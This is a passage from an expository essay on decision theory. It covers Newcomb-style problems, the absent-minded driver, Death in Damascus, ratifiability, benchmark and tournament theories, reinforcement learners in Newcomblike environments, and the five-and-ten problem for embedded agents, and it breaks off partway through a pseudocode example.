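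He suggests a way round part of the difficulty. The agent could suppose "I am the kind of agent who takes one box", which might easily have been true. Supposing this would not require her to reason about every follower of a theory throughout history or to suppose that mathematics is different.

### The absent-minded driver

An agent who chooses a policy may do better by randomising. The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein showed this in 1997 with the case of an absent-minded driver. His route has two intersections. He gets 0 if he exits at the first, 4 if he exits at the second, which takes him home, and 1 if he drives past both. The intersections look alike, and when he reaches one he cannot remember whether he has already passed the other.

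The driver has only one observation to respond to, so his policy consists of a single number, the probability *p* that he continues when he comes to an intersection. He exits at the second intersection with probability *p*(1 − *p*) and passes both with probability *p*². The ex ante value of the policy is therefore

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

The slope of this curve is 4 − 6*p*, so it peaks at *p* = 2/3, where the policy is worth 4/3, compared with 0 for always exiting and 1 for always continuing. No fixed act can get him home, because he would have to do different things at two places he can't tell apart.

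It is less obvious what the driver should do once he is on the road. Suppose he intends to continue with probability 2/3. He will certainly reach the first intersection and has a 2/3 chance of reaching the second. One natural rule divides his credence in that proportion, giving 3/5 to the first intersection and 2/5 to the second. He then asks, as a causal agent would, what his choice at this intersection can bring about, assuming that he keeps to his policy at the other. Exiting has an expected value of 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing is worth 2 at the first intersection, since he may still exit at the second, and 1 at the second, so its expected value is 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6. Since the two options are worth the same, he has no reason to depart from his plan.

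At other values of *p* the two acts are not equally good. The expected payoff of continuing minus that of exiting is (4 − 6*p*)/(1 + *p*), and the numerator is the slope of the ex ante curve. The causal driver wants to continue if he expects to do so less than two thirds of the time, and to exit if he expects to continue more often. He can therefore settle only on the policy that is best ex ante, even though he never compares whole policies.

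Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, investigated how far this agreement extends. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor might forecast Kim's choice by simulating her. If she gives equal credence to being the real Kim and the simulation, she should take one box even if she is a causal agent. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real box, and if she is real, it loses her only $1,000, so taking one box is worth $499,500 more on average than taking both. Cooper and colleagues generalised this to predictors and twins who do not literally simulate the agent, by finding rules for how much credence she should give to being each thing that depends on her policy.

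They proved that, under these rules, a causal agent can settle on a policy if and only if no small shift towards any act would, to a first approximation, raise the policy's ex ante value. The best policy always passes this test, as long as everything that depends on the agent's policy varies smoothly with it. But other policies may pass too, because the test measures only the slope of ex ante value at the policy being tested.

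Their main example is a variant of the prisoner's dilemma in which one twin, Theodora, decides twice and forgets the first occasion. The other twin, Dorothea, benefits only if Theodora cooperates both times. If Dorothea cooperates with probability *p*, Theodora cooperates on each occasion with probability *F*(*p*) = 1/6 + 2*p*² − (4/3)*p*³. Given Dorothea's payoffs, the ex ante value of her policy is 2(1 − *p*) + 3*F*(*p*)².

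| Dorothea's probability of cooperating | Ex ante value | Can a causal agent settle on it? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 | Yes |
| about 0.36 | 1.68 | Yes |
| about 0.88 | 2.19 | Yes |
| 1 | 2.08 | No |

An agent who maximises over policies cooperates with probability 0.88. A causal agent with these beliefs may do the same, but she may also settle on always defecting, or on cooperating with probability 0.36. She can settle on 0.36, the worst policy, because the curve is flat at its lowest point as well as at its highest.

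The agreement also has a limit that no adjustment of beliefs can remove. If a tiny change in Dorothea's policy could make Theodora's behaviour jump, there might be no slope to follow. Cooper and colleagues constructed such a problem with a single best policy, and proved that a causal agent cannot settle on that policy under any reasonable rule for dividing her credence. They call a rule reasonable if it gives some credence to being each exact copy of the agent that might exist, and none to being in a situation that could not arise.

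### Six theories in one table

The theories differ in how the agent supposes that she chooses something and in whether she first takes her observations into account. MacDermott and colleagues combined three ways of supposing with two ways of treating observations. An agent can condition on her choice, intervene on it in a physical model of causes, or intervene on it in a logical model, where changing her decision also changes the decisions of anything that runs the same code. She can choose an act given what she has observed, or choose a decision rule without conditioning on her observations. In these problems, a decision rule is the same as a policy.

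They tested the six resulting theories on the ordinary Newcomb's problem, the twin prisoner's dilemma and transparent Newcomb. In transparent Newcomb, Kim can see into both boxes, and the predictor fills the second if and only if it expects her to leave the $1,000 when she sees that box full.

| Theory | Quantity the agent maximises | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
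| Evidential | Expected utility given the act and the observation | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| Causal | Expected utility given a physical intervention on the act, and the observation | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
| Updateful functional | Expected utility given a logical intervention on the act, and the observation | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless evidential | Expected utility given the decision rule | One box | One box | Cooperate |
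| Updateless causal | Expected utility given a physical intervention on the decision rule | One box | One box | Defect |
| Functional | Expected utility given a logical intervention on the decision rule | One box | One box | Cooperate |

In transparent Newcomb, the agent's choice depends only on whether she updates. Once an updating agent has seen a full box, she remains certain that it is full whatever she supposes about her choice, so she takes the extra $1,000. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the agent observes nothing before choosing, so updating makes no difference. An updateless causal agent still defects there, because changing her own decision rule has no physical effect on her twin's. But she takes one box in both versions of Newcomb's problem, because her rule is a cause of the prediction.

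That last result depends on when the agent imagines choosing her policy. If the predictor had based its forecast on Kim's genes, no policy she could adopt after her birth would affect the forecast. Cooper and colleagues point out that a causal agent who chose her policy at any later time would still plan to take both boxes. Their theorems therefore use evidential ex ante value, on which the policy counts as evidence about the prediction however the prediction was made.

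MacDermott and colleagues describe functional decision theory as causal decision theory with two changes: the agent chooses rules instead of acts, and causation is logical instead of physical. Kim could run a randomised trial to learn about physical causes, but nobody can yet say, even in principle, what experiment would reveal the effects of a logical intervention. The updateless evidential theory avoids this problem because it needs only correlations between decision rules and results. It gives the same three answers as functional decision theory, and seems to differ only in cases such as the smoking lesion, which some philosophers think are not well defined. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider it an adequate substitute.

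### Is the best theory the one whose followers get most?

Yudkowsky and Soares defend functional decision theory mainly by its results. Among agents who repeatedly face Newcomb's problem and then the smoking lesion, those who take one box and smoke will have the highest average utility. Functional agents do both by following a single rule, whereas causal agents smoke but take both boxes, and naive evidential agents take one box but don't smoke.

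Causal decision theorists usually reply that Newcomb's predictor rewards people for being irrational, so the wealth of one-boxers proves nothing. One can always invent a problem that rewards a bad theory, and Yudkowsky and Soares themselves describe one in which a predictor enriches exactly those agents who always take the alphabetically first option. But they deny that Newcomb's problem is of this kind. Its predictor responds only to the choice it expects, however the agent arrives at it, so anyone can get the million by predictably taking one box.

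In *Success-First Decision Theories*, Greene (2018) develops the appeal to results into a method. He suggests that a decision theorist should work like a pharmacologist testing a drug, except that the experiments are imaginary. The outcome depends on what the experimenter varies. If she varies only the act and holds the forecast fixed, taking both boxes always brings an extra $1,000. If she varies the agent's decision theory, the forecast changes with it, and agents whose theory recommends one box end up far richer. Greene thinks the two sides really disagree about which of these to vary. He prefers to vary the theory, because he finds it odd that rationality should hold someone back once we have removed all differences in ability, belief and luck.

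Greene considers the test fair only if the agents have accurate beliefs and unlimited capacity to calculate, and the rewards do not refer to the theory the agents use. If a demon killed all causal decision theorists, that would not count against their theory, just as poisoning every patient who took a flu treatment would not make the treatment ineffective.

Even with these restrictions, he suspects that no decision theory does best in every fair experiment. If he is right, the test can only rank theories relative to a collection of problems. He also finds that the earlier theories of this type don't achieve their own aim. McClennen's agent sticks to her resolutions, but she has made none if she first hears of the prediction when she is already in front of the boxes. Meacham's agent follows the strategy she would have chosen from her initial credences, before she had any evidence. If she evaluates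 strategies causally, her choice depends on how likely she thinks it is that the prediction still lies ahead. With a nearly perfect predictor, she would plan to take both boxes if that probability was below about one in a thousand, and it is hard to say what it should be without any evidence. Greene thinks that functional decision theory might avoid this problem, because it does not refer to times.

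Schwarz doubts that functional agents do better in the first place, since this depends on how we count. Suppose that 100 functional agents and 100 causal agents face transparent Newcomb, with a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time:

| | See a full box | See an empty box | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 functional agents | 99 agents, who get $1,000,000 each | 1 agent, who gets $1,000 | $990,010 |
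| 100 causal agents | 1 agent, who gets $1,001,000 | 99 agents, who get $1,000 each | $11,000 |

The functional agents are much richer on average, but among agents who see a full box, the causal ones leave with $1,000 more than the others. The group averages depend on which situations each kind of agent tends to face. Comparing agents in the same situation removes that difference, and Schwarz thinks this comparison is closer to what a theory of rational choice is about.

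Schwarz makes the same point with a case of blackmail. Someone can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer one dollar, and knows they will never be blackmailed again. Functional decision theory recommends refusing, because blackmailers tend to leave people alone if they expect them to refuse. Schwarz calls this advice insane, since the person is already being blackmailed and cannot choose not to be. He admits that this will not persuade anyone who shares Yudkowsky and Soares's judgement, because neither side can prove its case from neutral premises.

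Agents who refuse to pay can still have an advantage, but Schwarz thinks their values can explain it. If someone would rather be ruined than give in, she should also refuse under causal decision theory. If Kim cares about her twin's winnings as much as her own, she should cooperate. An engineer who wanted to build a successful agent for a world like ours could therefore give a causal agent different utilities. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but situations like that hardly ever arise.

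Schwarz also describes a case where functional agents seem to do worse by either way of counting. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If having no children were the right choice under that theory, he would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. So under functional decision theory, he should have children. A causal agent in his position would have none and live a better life.

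A reader commented on the essay that many of these cases are impossible if the predictions are perfect, because a perfect blackmailer never approaches someone who would refuse, and a causal agent never sees a full box. If the predictions are only reliable, the reader added, functional agents face situations where they lose less often than situations where they gain. In the case of the man whose father faced the same choice, the reader argued that the grandfather must have faced it too, and so on back, until the story could no longer explain how anyone came to exist. Schwarz answered that he had always meant the predictions to be fallible, so none of his cases was impossible. He agreed that selfish functional agents often do better on average across a population, but did not accept that average as the test. He would judge each theory by how it performs across a wide range of problems, however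 the agent came to face them, though he conceded that he could not prove this was the better test.

We can argue for policies by questioning whether we can set aside how the agent came to face a problem. We can treat a decision problem as a process into which we insert a decision procedure. The process uses the procedure, perhaps once when a predictor imagines the agent's choice and again when she chooses, and ends with some amount of utility. We can then blame a decision theory for its results only if the credences the problem gives the agent match what would happen with her procedure inserted. The smoking lesion fails this condition for causal agents. If everyone followed causal decision theory and enjoyed smoking, they would all smoke, with or without the lesion, and there would be no correlation between smoking and cancer for them to know about. Transparent Newcomb and the counterfactual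 mugging work with any procedure we insert. If we judge a procedure by its average result over the whole process, the best one follows the policy with the highest ex ante value, so Kim should pay the $100.

The same argument can start from the idea of a single agent. We normally regard a person's decisions as serving common purposes, and think something has gone wrong if some defeat others. When Kim refuses to pay on tails, she saves $100 at the expense of the Kim who would have won $10,000 on heads. This gives her a reason to pay if she cares about both results. But she may care only about what happens given how the coin actually landed. In that case she shares no purpose with the Kim who would have seen heads, and refusing isn't a failure of coherence.

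We could also apply a stricter requirement that credences match what happens, under which Kim's beliefs must be accurate every time the process consults her, including when the predictor only imagines her. Under this requirement, when she sees tails, she should think that she might be imaginary and that paying might earn her the $10,000. An agent who updates on her observations can accept this reasoning, as Cooper and colleagues' causal agents do.

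Updateless choice also requires a prior, a set of credences from before any observation, which the other theories do not need. Causal and evidential agents use their current credences. It is unclear what this prior would be for a real person, or which mathematical truths it should already include. The choice of prior can determine what the agent should do. Kim should pay in the counterfactual mugging if her prior gives heads a probability above about 1 per cent. If her prior already includes the result of the toss, the policy of paying is worth −100, and she should refuse.

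## What happens when an option's value depends on which option the agent expects to choose?

A causal agent evaluates her options using her current credences, but those can change while she deliberates. If someone has already predicted her choice, becoming more confident that she will choose an option also changes what she should believe about her situation. This can change which option is best, though not in Newcomb's problem, where taking both boxes always has the higher causal value.

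### Death in Damascus

Allan Gibbard and William Harper gave the standard example in the 1970s. In a version that adds a small penalty for travelling, Death has an appointment with Kim tomorrow. She can stay in Aleppo or go to Damascus, and she will die if Death is in the same city. Death is a perfect predictor and has already arranged to be in the city she will choose. Surviving is worth 10 to her, dying is worth 0, and travelling to Damascus subtracts 1.

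| Option | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Aleppo | 0 | 10 |
| Go to Damascus | 9 | −1 |

Let *p* be Kim's credence that she will be in Aleppo. Since Death's predictions are perfect, *p* is also her credence that Death will be there. The causal values are therefore:

U(Aleppo) = 10(1 − p)

U(Damascus) = 9p − (1 − p) = 10p − 1

| Credence *p* that she will be in Aleppo | Value of Aleppo | Value of Damascus |
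|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | −1 |
| 0.25 | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.55 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 7 |
| 1 | 0 | 9 |

Each city looks worse the more Kim expects to be there. If *p* is below 0.55, Aleppo scores higher, but once she decides on Aleppo, *p* rises to 1 and Damascus is ahead by 9. If *p* is above 0.55, Damascus scores higher, but once she decides to go there, *p* falls to 0 and Aleppo is ahead by 11.

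In an ordinary problem, the options' scores stay the same while the agent compares them. Kim's two scores change with *p*, and comparing them gives her a reason to change *p*, so she has no fixed function to maximise. She can at most look for a fixed point, a credence that the comparison gives her no reason to change. The only one is *p* = 0.55.

Evidential decision theory avoids the problem. Given that Kim stays in Aleppo, she is certain to die there, which is worth 0. Given that she goes to Damascus, she is certain to die after a tiring journey, which is worth −1. Staying is therefore better whatever the value of *p*, so according to the theory she should stay.

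Abelard Podgorski, in *Tournament Decision Theory* (2022), calls the general phenomenon decision-dependence and finds it outside decision theory too. Suppose someone judges options partly by how good they are for her own children, and must choose which of two children to adopt. Whichever child she adopts becomes the one whose interests count, so she has two evaluations of the choice and no neutral one. The problem arises because the choice changes what she values, not because of her beliefs.

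### Using the credences she has now

Kim could maximise with her present credences. If *p* is 0.25 she stays in Aleppo, and if it is 0.8 she goes to Damascus. This gives her a definite answer unless *p* is exactly 0.55.

But this rule makes Kim's choice depend on something that seems irrelevant. Suppose she knows she is lazy and will probably not bother to leave Aleppo. Her laziness is then a reason to set out for Damascus. Joyce objects that the evidence Kim starts with should not decide the matter, because her credences about her own choice are up to her. She can produce conclusive evidence to the contrary just by choosing. Some philosophers deny that she can have such credences at all while she deliberates. The rule also lets her carry out an act that looks like a mistake at the moment she decides on it.

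### Ratifiable options

Jeffrey proposed a test for this kind of mistake. A decision is ratifiable if the act it selects still has the highest expected utility given the credences the agent would have once she had finally decided on that act. He introduced the test to make evidential decision theory agree with causal decision theory in Newcomb's problem. If Kim has decided to take only the opaque box, she is nearly certain that it is full, and taking both would bring her an extra $1,000. If she has decided to take both, she is nearly certain that the opaque box is empty, and taking only that box would lose her $1,000. So taking both boxes is the only ratifiable decision.

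Jeffrey's test requires Kim to imagine deciding on one act and performing another. Deciding on an act can also differ in value from performing it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, driving through a flooded stretch of road may be the quickest way to get somewhere, but deciding to drive through it is a bad idea because the water may swamp the car. Harper and Paul Weirich therefore test an option by supposing that the agent actually carries it out, and they use causal values. Jeffrey later conceded that his version does not match causal decision theory in every case.

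In Death in Damascus, neither city is ratifiable. If rationality requires ratifiability, Kim cannot choose rationally. If she may ignore the requirement when no option meets it, she may go to either city, and the cost of the journey no longer affects which choice is rational.

The test can also leave only an option that nobody would want. In an example from Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden, a perfect predictor fills three crates according to which one it expects the agent to choose:

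| Option | Predicted A | Predicted B | Predicted C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crate A | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Crate B | 1,001 | 0 | 0 |
| Crate C | 0 | 1 | 0 |

An agent who decides on A would do better with B, and an agent who decides on B would do better with C. Only C is ratifiable, but it is certain to be empty if the agent chooses it.

An unpredictable coin can sometimes provide the missing ratifiable option. Suppose the journey is free, and Death can foresee that Kim will toss a fair coin but not how it will land. Once she has decided to toss it, she thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, so neither city looks better than following the coin. But Ahmed found that even a small charge for the coin stops tossing it from being ratifiable. If life is worth 1,000 and the coin costs 1, tossing it is worth 499. Whatever Kim believes about where Death is, at least one city has a causal value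 of 500 or more, so tossing the coin never has the highest causal value. Yet buying the coin would give her an even chance of surviving, while choosing a city herself would give her none.

### Deliberating until nothing changes

Instead of testing each option separately, Kim could let her credences and her evaluation adjust to each other. Brian Skyrms and Eells studied this process in the 1980s, and Frank Arntzenius (2008) and Joyce (2012) later based accounts of rational deliberation on it. It goes as follows:

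1. Kim starts with a provisional credence *p* that she will be in Aleppo, which also determines her credence about where Death will be.
2. She calculates the causal value of each city.
3. She becomes somewhat more confident that she will choose the city with the higher value.
4. She revises her credence about Death to match, and calculates again.
5. She stops when the values give her no reason to change her credence.

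Suppose she starts at 0.25 and shifts *p* by 0.02 for every unit by which one city is ahead:

| Round | *p* | Value of Aleppo | Value of Damascus | Change in *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 7.50 | 1.50 | +0.12 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 6.30 | 2.70 | +0.072 |
| 3 | 0.442 | 5.58 | 3.42 | +0.043 |
| 4 | 0.485 | 5.15 | 3.85 | +0.026 |

The gap shrinks by 40 per cent in each round, so *p* approaches 0.55 from any starting point. Her laziness no longer affects the result, but the size of her adjustments still does. If she shifted *p* by 0.1 for every unit instead, she would jump from 0.25 to 0.85 and back indefinitely.

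In most problems this procedure leads to full confidence in one option. In Newcomb's problem Kim becomes certain that she will take both boxes. But some problems have several fixed points. Suppose she must choose between box A and box B. If the predictor expected her to choose A, it put $10,000 in A and nothing in B. If it expected her to choose B, it paid $1,000,000 into her bank account yesterday and put $1,000 in B and nothing in A. With a perfect predictor, A has the higher causal value if her credence that she will choose A is above 1/11, and B does if it is below. She could therefore become certain of either choice, depending on her initial credence. The boxes tie at exactly 1/11, but the slightest change in her credence would lead her away from that point.

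Schwarz asks whether an agent may rationally end up at any fixed point, only at those she could reach by some particular process, or only at the best ones by some measure. He prefers the last answer. On that view, we still maximise at a later stage to choose among fixed points, but we need a new quantity to maximise.

### What should Kim do at the fixed point?

At *p* = 0.55, both cities are worth 4.5, but Kim still has to be in one of them tomorrow. The tie disappears as soon as she leans towards either city, because the other then looks better, whereas an ordinary tie remains when the agent picks an option.

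On Arntzenius and Joyce's view, the rational part of her deliberation ends when she is 55 per cent confident that she will stay, and whatever she does next results from that state of mind. They do not claim that she should randomise, staying with probability 0.55. She may have no way of randomising, or someone may penalise her for it.

Podgorski questions whether this changes the subject, since Kim asked what to do and was told what to believe. Joyce can reply with the philosopher David Velleman's view that a decision is a self-fulfilling belief about what one will do. On that view, being 55 per cent confident is already a sort of decision. Other philosophers, including Ahmed, insist that deliberation should settle on an option. Even Arntzenius and Joyce disagree about the regret Kim is bound to feel once she has chosen. Arntzenius counts it against the rationality of her choice, and Joyce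 does not.

The fixed point also barely reflects the asymmetry in the problem. Many people think Kim should clearly stay in Aleppo, since she is going to die and might as well avoid the journey. The disutility of the journey raises her equilibrium credence in staying only from 0.5 to 0.55, and at that credence the two cities have equal value.

### The psychopath button

Andy Egan (2007) used a starker asymmetry to argue that causal decision theory is wrong. In his example, Paul would like to live in a world without psychopaths, and he has a button that would kill all of them. He is fairly sure he is not a psychopath, but he is certain only a psychopath would press the button. He would much rather live among psychopaths than die.

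Suppose not pressing the button is worth 0, and pressing it is worth 10 if Paul is not a psychopath and −100 if he is. While he expects not to press, his credence that he is a psychopath is 0.05. The causal value of pressing is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, so on his present credences he should press. But if he presses, he will certainly die, so evidential decision theory gives pressing a value of −100.

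Schwarz answers that causal decision theory only superficially recommends pressing. As Paul becomes inclined to press, he should suspect that he is a psychopath, which makes pressing look worse. With these numbers, the two options tie when his credence that he is a psychopath reaches 1/11, at which point he is about 4 per cent confident that he will press. He should therefore end up undecided. The theory then doesn't recommend pressing, but it still ranks pressing and not pressing equally, which is hard to accept when one of them is certain to kill him. Ahmed considers this kind of answer an alternative to causal decision theory, and an untenable one.

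In *Smokers and psychos* (2010), however, Ahmed argues that Egan's cases don't refute causal decision theory if Newcomb's problem hasn't already. A causal theorist has already accepted that an act can be right even though it is terrible news. Williamson also defends the theory in *Causal Decision Theory is Safe from Psychopaths* (2019), but acknowledges that such cases have led many philosophers to modify or abandon it.

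Solomon suggests in *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* that part of the intuition comes from caution about risk, which would also soften the case. Under Buchak's risk-averse rule, again using the square of the probability, pressing scores −100 + 0.9025 × 110, or about −0.7. Paul should therefore leave the button alone even with his present credences, and this choice is ratifiable. But the result depends on how bad death is and how sure he is of his sanity. If his credence that he is a psychopath were 0.01, the same rule would favour pressing.

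### Comparing how much the agent would regret each option

Kim will regret either choice, but she will regret it less if she stays in Aleppo. If she stays, she will prefer to have gone to Damascus by a margin of 9, whereas if she goes, she will prefer to have stayed by a margin of 11.

We can turn this into a rule. Let V<sub>X</sub>(Y) be the causal value of *Y* given that the agent is going to choose *X*. Then *X* beats *Y* if

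V<sub>X</sub>(X) − V<sub>X</sub>(Y) > V<sub>Y</sub>(Y) − V<sub>Y</sub>(X)

Each side is an option's lead over its rival, calculated with the credences of someone who has chosen that option. Aleppo trails by 9 and Damascus by 11, so Kim should stay in Aleppo. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes leads by 1,000 and taking one trails by 1,000. For Paul, leaving the button alone trails by 4.5 and pressing it trails by 100. The rule matches many people's judgements in all these cases, and agents can apply it without knowing how likely they are to choose each option.

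Comparing margins works less well for the two boxes where the predictor may have paid Kim $1,000,000. Box A is better by $10,000 if she expects to choose A, and box B is better by only $1,000 if she expects to choose B. She should therefore choose A under this rule, although people who choose B end up far richer. Podgorski points out that one could permit both boxes by comparing margins only when neither option is ratifiable.

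The rule is also hard to extend to three or more options. In *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem* (2013), Wedgwood wanted to stay close to causal decision theory while accommodating Egan's cases. His theory, now known as benchmark theory, scores each option by how far its value exceeds a benchmark, such as the average value of all the options, given that the agent chooses the option being scored. With two options, this gives the same ranking as comparing their leads.

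Podgorski describes a case where it goes wrong with three options. Using Kim's numbers, suppose she can also go to Babylon, where she will certainly die unpleasantly, an outcome worth −2. If Death predicted Babylon, his relatives will catch her wherever she goes, and the outcome will also be worth −2.

| Option | Given that she chooses Aleppo | Given that she chooses Damascus | Given that she chooses Babylon |
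|---|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | 0 | 10 | −2 |
| Damascus | 9 | −1 | −2 |
| Babylon | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Average | 2.33 | 2.33 | −2 |

Aleppo falls short of its benchmark by 2.33 and Damascus by 3.33. Babylon matches its benchmark, so by this measure Kim should go there, even though she could never do better in Babylon than in either of the other cities. To avoid this result, Wedgwood excludes options that don't deserve to be taken seriously before he calculates the benchmark. But if Babylon were very slightly better when Death predicted it, no other option would dominate it, and it would go from excluded to required.

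Benchmark theory is also menu-dependent, meaning that its ranking of two options can depend on which other options are available. Suppose instead that going to Babylon would be worth 0 if Death predicted Aleppo, and −6 otherwise. Aleppo would then fall short of its benchmark by 3 and Damascus by only 2. Adding Babylon, which is never better than Aleppo, would therefore be enough to make the theory recommend Damascus to Kim.

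Podgorski's own proposal is to compare options in pairs, like teams in a tournament. The comparison of leads decides each match, and a further rule is needed to pick the winners. For illustration, he uses the top cycle, the smallest group of options whose members all beat every option outside it. In the case with the murderous relatives, Aleppo beats both Damascus and Babylon, so it is the only permissible choice. The proposal also implies that Kim should pay for the coin when Death can't foresee the toss.

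A tournament does not always rank the options. With Hare and Hedden's crates, B beats A, C beats B, and A beats C. No scores could put every winner above the option it beats, so the agent cannot be maximising a quantity when it makes these comparisons. All three crates are permissible, even though A would be forbidden if B were the only alternative.

### Briggs's impossibility result

It is natural to hope for a cleverer formula that would give each option a single overall score without these difficulties. In *Decision-Theoretic Paradoxes as Voting Paradoxes* (2010), Briggs treats each option as both a candidate and a voter. The voter for option *X* ranks all the candidates with the credences of someone who is going to choose *X*. Briggs then considers two conditions on the overall ranking, which Podgorski restates as follows:

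- If every voter likes *A* at least as much as *B*, and some voter likes it more, *A* should rank above *B*.
- How *A* ranks against *B* should depend only on the votes of *A* and *B*.

Each condition seems reasonable. The first is a kind of dominance principle. The second keeps the opinion of someone who has chosen *C* out of a comparison between *A* and *B*. But no overall score can always satisfy both, as a small example shows:

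| Option | Value to the voter for A | Value to the voter for B | Value to the voter for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The voters for A and B both prefer A to B. If the voter for C agreed with them, the dominance condition would require A to rank above B. Since that voter's opinion is not supposed to matter, A must rank above B here too. Similarly, the voters for B and C prefer B to C, and the voters for C and A prefer C to A. So A would need a higher score than B, B a higher score than C, and C a higher score than A.

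Every theory that gives each option a single score must therefore violate at least one condition in some cases. Evidential decision theory scores each option only by the value its own voter gives it, and violates dominance in Newcomb's problem. Benchmark theory violates dominance when it recommends that Kim go to Babylon. A causal agent who uses her present credences averages all the votes, so her confidence that she will choose C can affect how A compares with B. Podgorski's tournament doesn't use an overall score, and it permits all three options.

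Podgorski also considers a stronger assumption, that adding a third option never changes how two options compare. The comparison can then depend only on the values that the two options' own voters give to those two options. He proves that it depends only on the value each option gets from its own voter, which is its evidential value. Anyone who wants to take both boxes on the basis of a single score must therefore let a third option change how two others compare in some cases.

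### What happens when an agent learns the values

An agent could also learn the value of each option by trial and error. Many reinforcement learning algorithms estimate the reward for each action, update the estimates from experience, and increasingly favour the action with the highest estimate. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies what such learners do when the rewards depend on both their actions and their policy, which is the probability they give each action in each situation. One of its examples is a self-driving car that learns to drive cautiously. Once other drivers know its policy, they may cut in front of it more often.

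"Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments" proves that if a learner's policy converges, it must converge to a ratifiable one, meaning that every action the policy gives positive probability has the highest expected reward, given that the learner follows that policy. The proof assumes that in the long run the learner almost always takes the action it estimates to be best, and that its estimates become accurate if its policy converges. The learner therefore can't converge to a policy under which some other action is better, because it would eventually learn this and change its policy.

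In this version of Newcomb's problem, always taking one box earns 10 and always taking both earns 5, but under any given policy, taking both earns 5 more than taking one. If the learner keeps trying both actions, it can therefore settle only on taking both boxes. A learner that eventually stops trying one of them may never correct a low estimate for taking both boxes, and so may carry on taking one.

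Even in Death in Damascus, where randomising is ratifiable, the learner may miss the best policy. Suppose Death knows only Kim's probability *p* of staying in Aleppo, and chooses his own city at random with the same probabilities. Her average payoff is

p × 10(1 − p) + (1 − p) × (10p − 1) = 21p − 20p² − 1

This is highest at *p* = 0.525, where it is 4.5125. The only ratifiable policy is still *p* = 0.55, which yields 4.5. A learner in Kim's position could not settle on 0.525, because Aleppo would yield more than Damascus at that *p*, so the learner would start choosing Aleppo more often. It responds to the difference between the two cities' yields at the current *p* and doesn't account for how changing *p* also changes where Death goes.

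Bell and colleagues proved that a ratifiable policy always exists if the rewards and transitions between situations vary continuously with the policy. But a learner may be unable to reach it. An epsilon-greedy learner, a common design, nearly always takes the action with the highest estimated value and occasionally tries the others. When the journey to Damascus is free, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. This learner always strongly favours one city, so it never settles on a policy.

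Another design, softmax, gives every action a probability that rises with its estimated value, and gradually favours the action with the highest estimate more strongly. It can learn to randomise. Bell and colleagues ran experiments with a version of Death in Damascus where dying in Aleppo was worth half as much as surviving. Softmax learners reliably found the ratifiable policy, which is to choose Aleppo two thirds of the time, as long as they increased this preference slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues constructed another problem, with three actions, in which the only ratifiable policy is to choose each equally often. A learner close to that policy tends to move away from it, and they proved that softmax learners almost surely never converge to it.

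The proportion of time a learner spends on each action can converge even if its policy doesn't, but Bell and colleagues suspect that sometimes neither converges. They had learners play rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who copied their probabilities, with a win worth 1 and a loss worth −10. The epsilon-greedy learners kept changing their favourite action, and stayed with each one for longer and longer.

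## Can an agent compare options when it can predict its own choice?

While Kim deliberated about Aleppo and Damascus, her credence about where she would go kept changing. But an agent that understood its own workings well enough, such as a program that can read its own code, might work out in advance which option it will take. To compare its options, it must then ask what would follow from acts it knows it won't perform, and the usual ways of answering that question can fail.

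### An agent inside its own decision problem

Argmax needs a function that scores every option, including the ones the agent will reject. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent, Alexei, who has such a function because he is playing a video game. He is not part of the game, so he can work out what each sequence of button presses would do without having to think about himself. A second agent, Emmy, lives inside the environment she wants to affect. Her choice is a fact about that environment, where only one of her possible acts ever happens, and she does not start with a function that covers the others.

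Kim's table of parties was a function of this kind, and whoever drew it up could fill in every row because they stood outside the problem. Demski and Garrabrant think that this outside view makes decision problems look easier than they are. When we ask how another agent would do in the same problem, we have already divided the world into an agent and an environment in which that agent can be replaced. They consider making this division most of the task, and an agent inside the world cannot simply observe where the division lies.

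The difficulty shows up in the evidential formula. Suppose Kim can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, cares only about the money, and is certain that she will take the ten. To value the five, she needs her credence that she will have $5 given that she takes it:

P(has $5 | takes the five) = P(has $5 and takes the five) / P(takes the five) = 0/0

The five therefore has no evidential value, and Kim has nothing to compare with the value of the ten. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, point out that no rejected act has an evidential value if the agent and its environment are deterministic and the agent describes them accurately enough. An ideal Bayesian agent can't avoid this by not working out what it will choose, because its credences must give probability 1 to every logical truth. If it knows its own program, it also knows what the program will return.

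One possible solution is to treat conditional probability as basic, as the philosopher Alan Hájek would prefer in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, rather than define it as a ratio. It can then have a value even when the condition has probability zero, so Kim could be certain that she would have $5 given that she took the five. But the calculation would be only as good as the conditional credences she started with. If they were absurd, she would never take the five, and so would never discover that they were wrong.

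### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that reasons with proofs instead of probabilities never has to divide by zero, but it can still go wrong. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with two short programs, each of which can refer to the other's code. One is the agent, *A*, and the other is its universe, *U*, which returns the amount of money the agent gets:

```
A:  for a fixed time, look for proofs of sentences of the form
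        (A = 5 → U = x) and (A = 10 → U = y),
    where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10
    if one of the proofs has x greater than y, return 5
    otherwise, return 10

U:  if A = 10, return 10
    if A = 5, return 5
```

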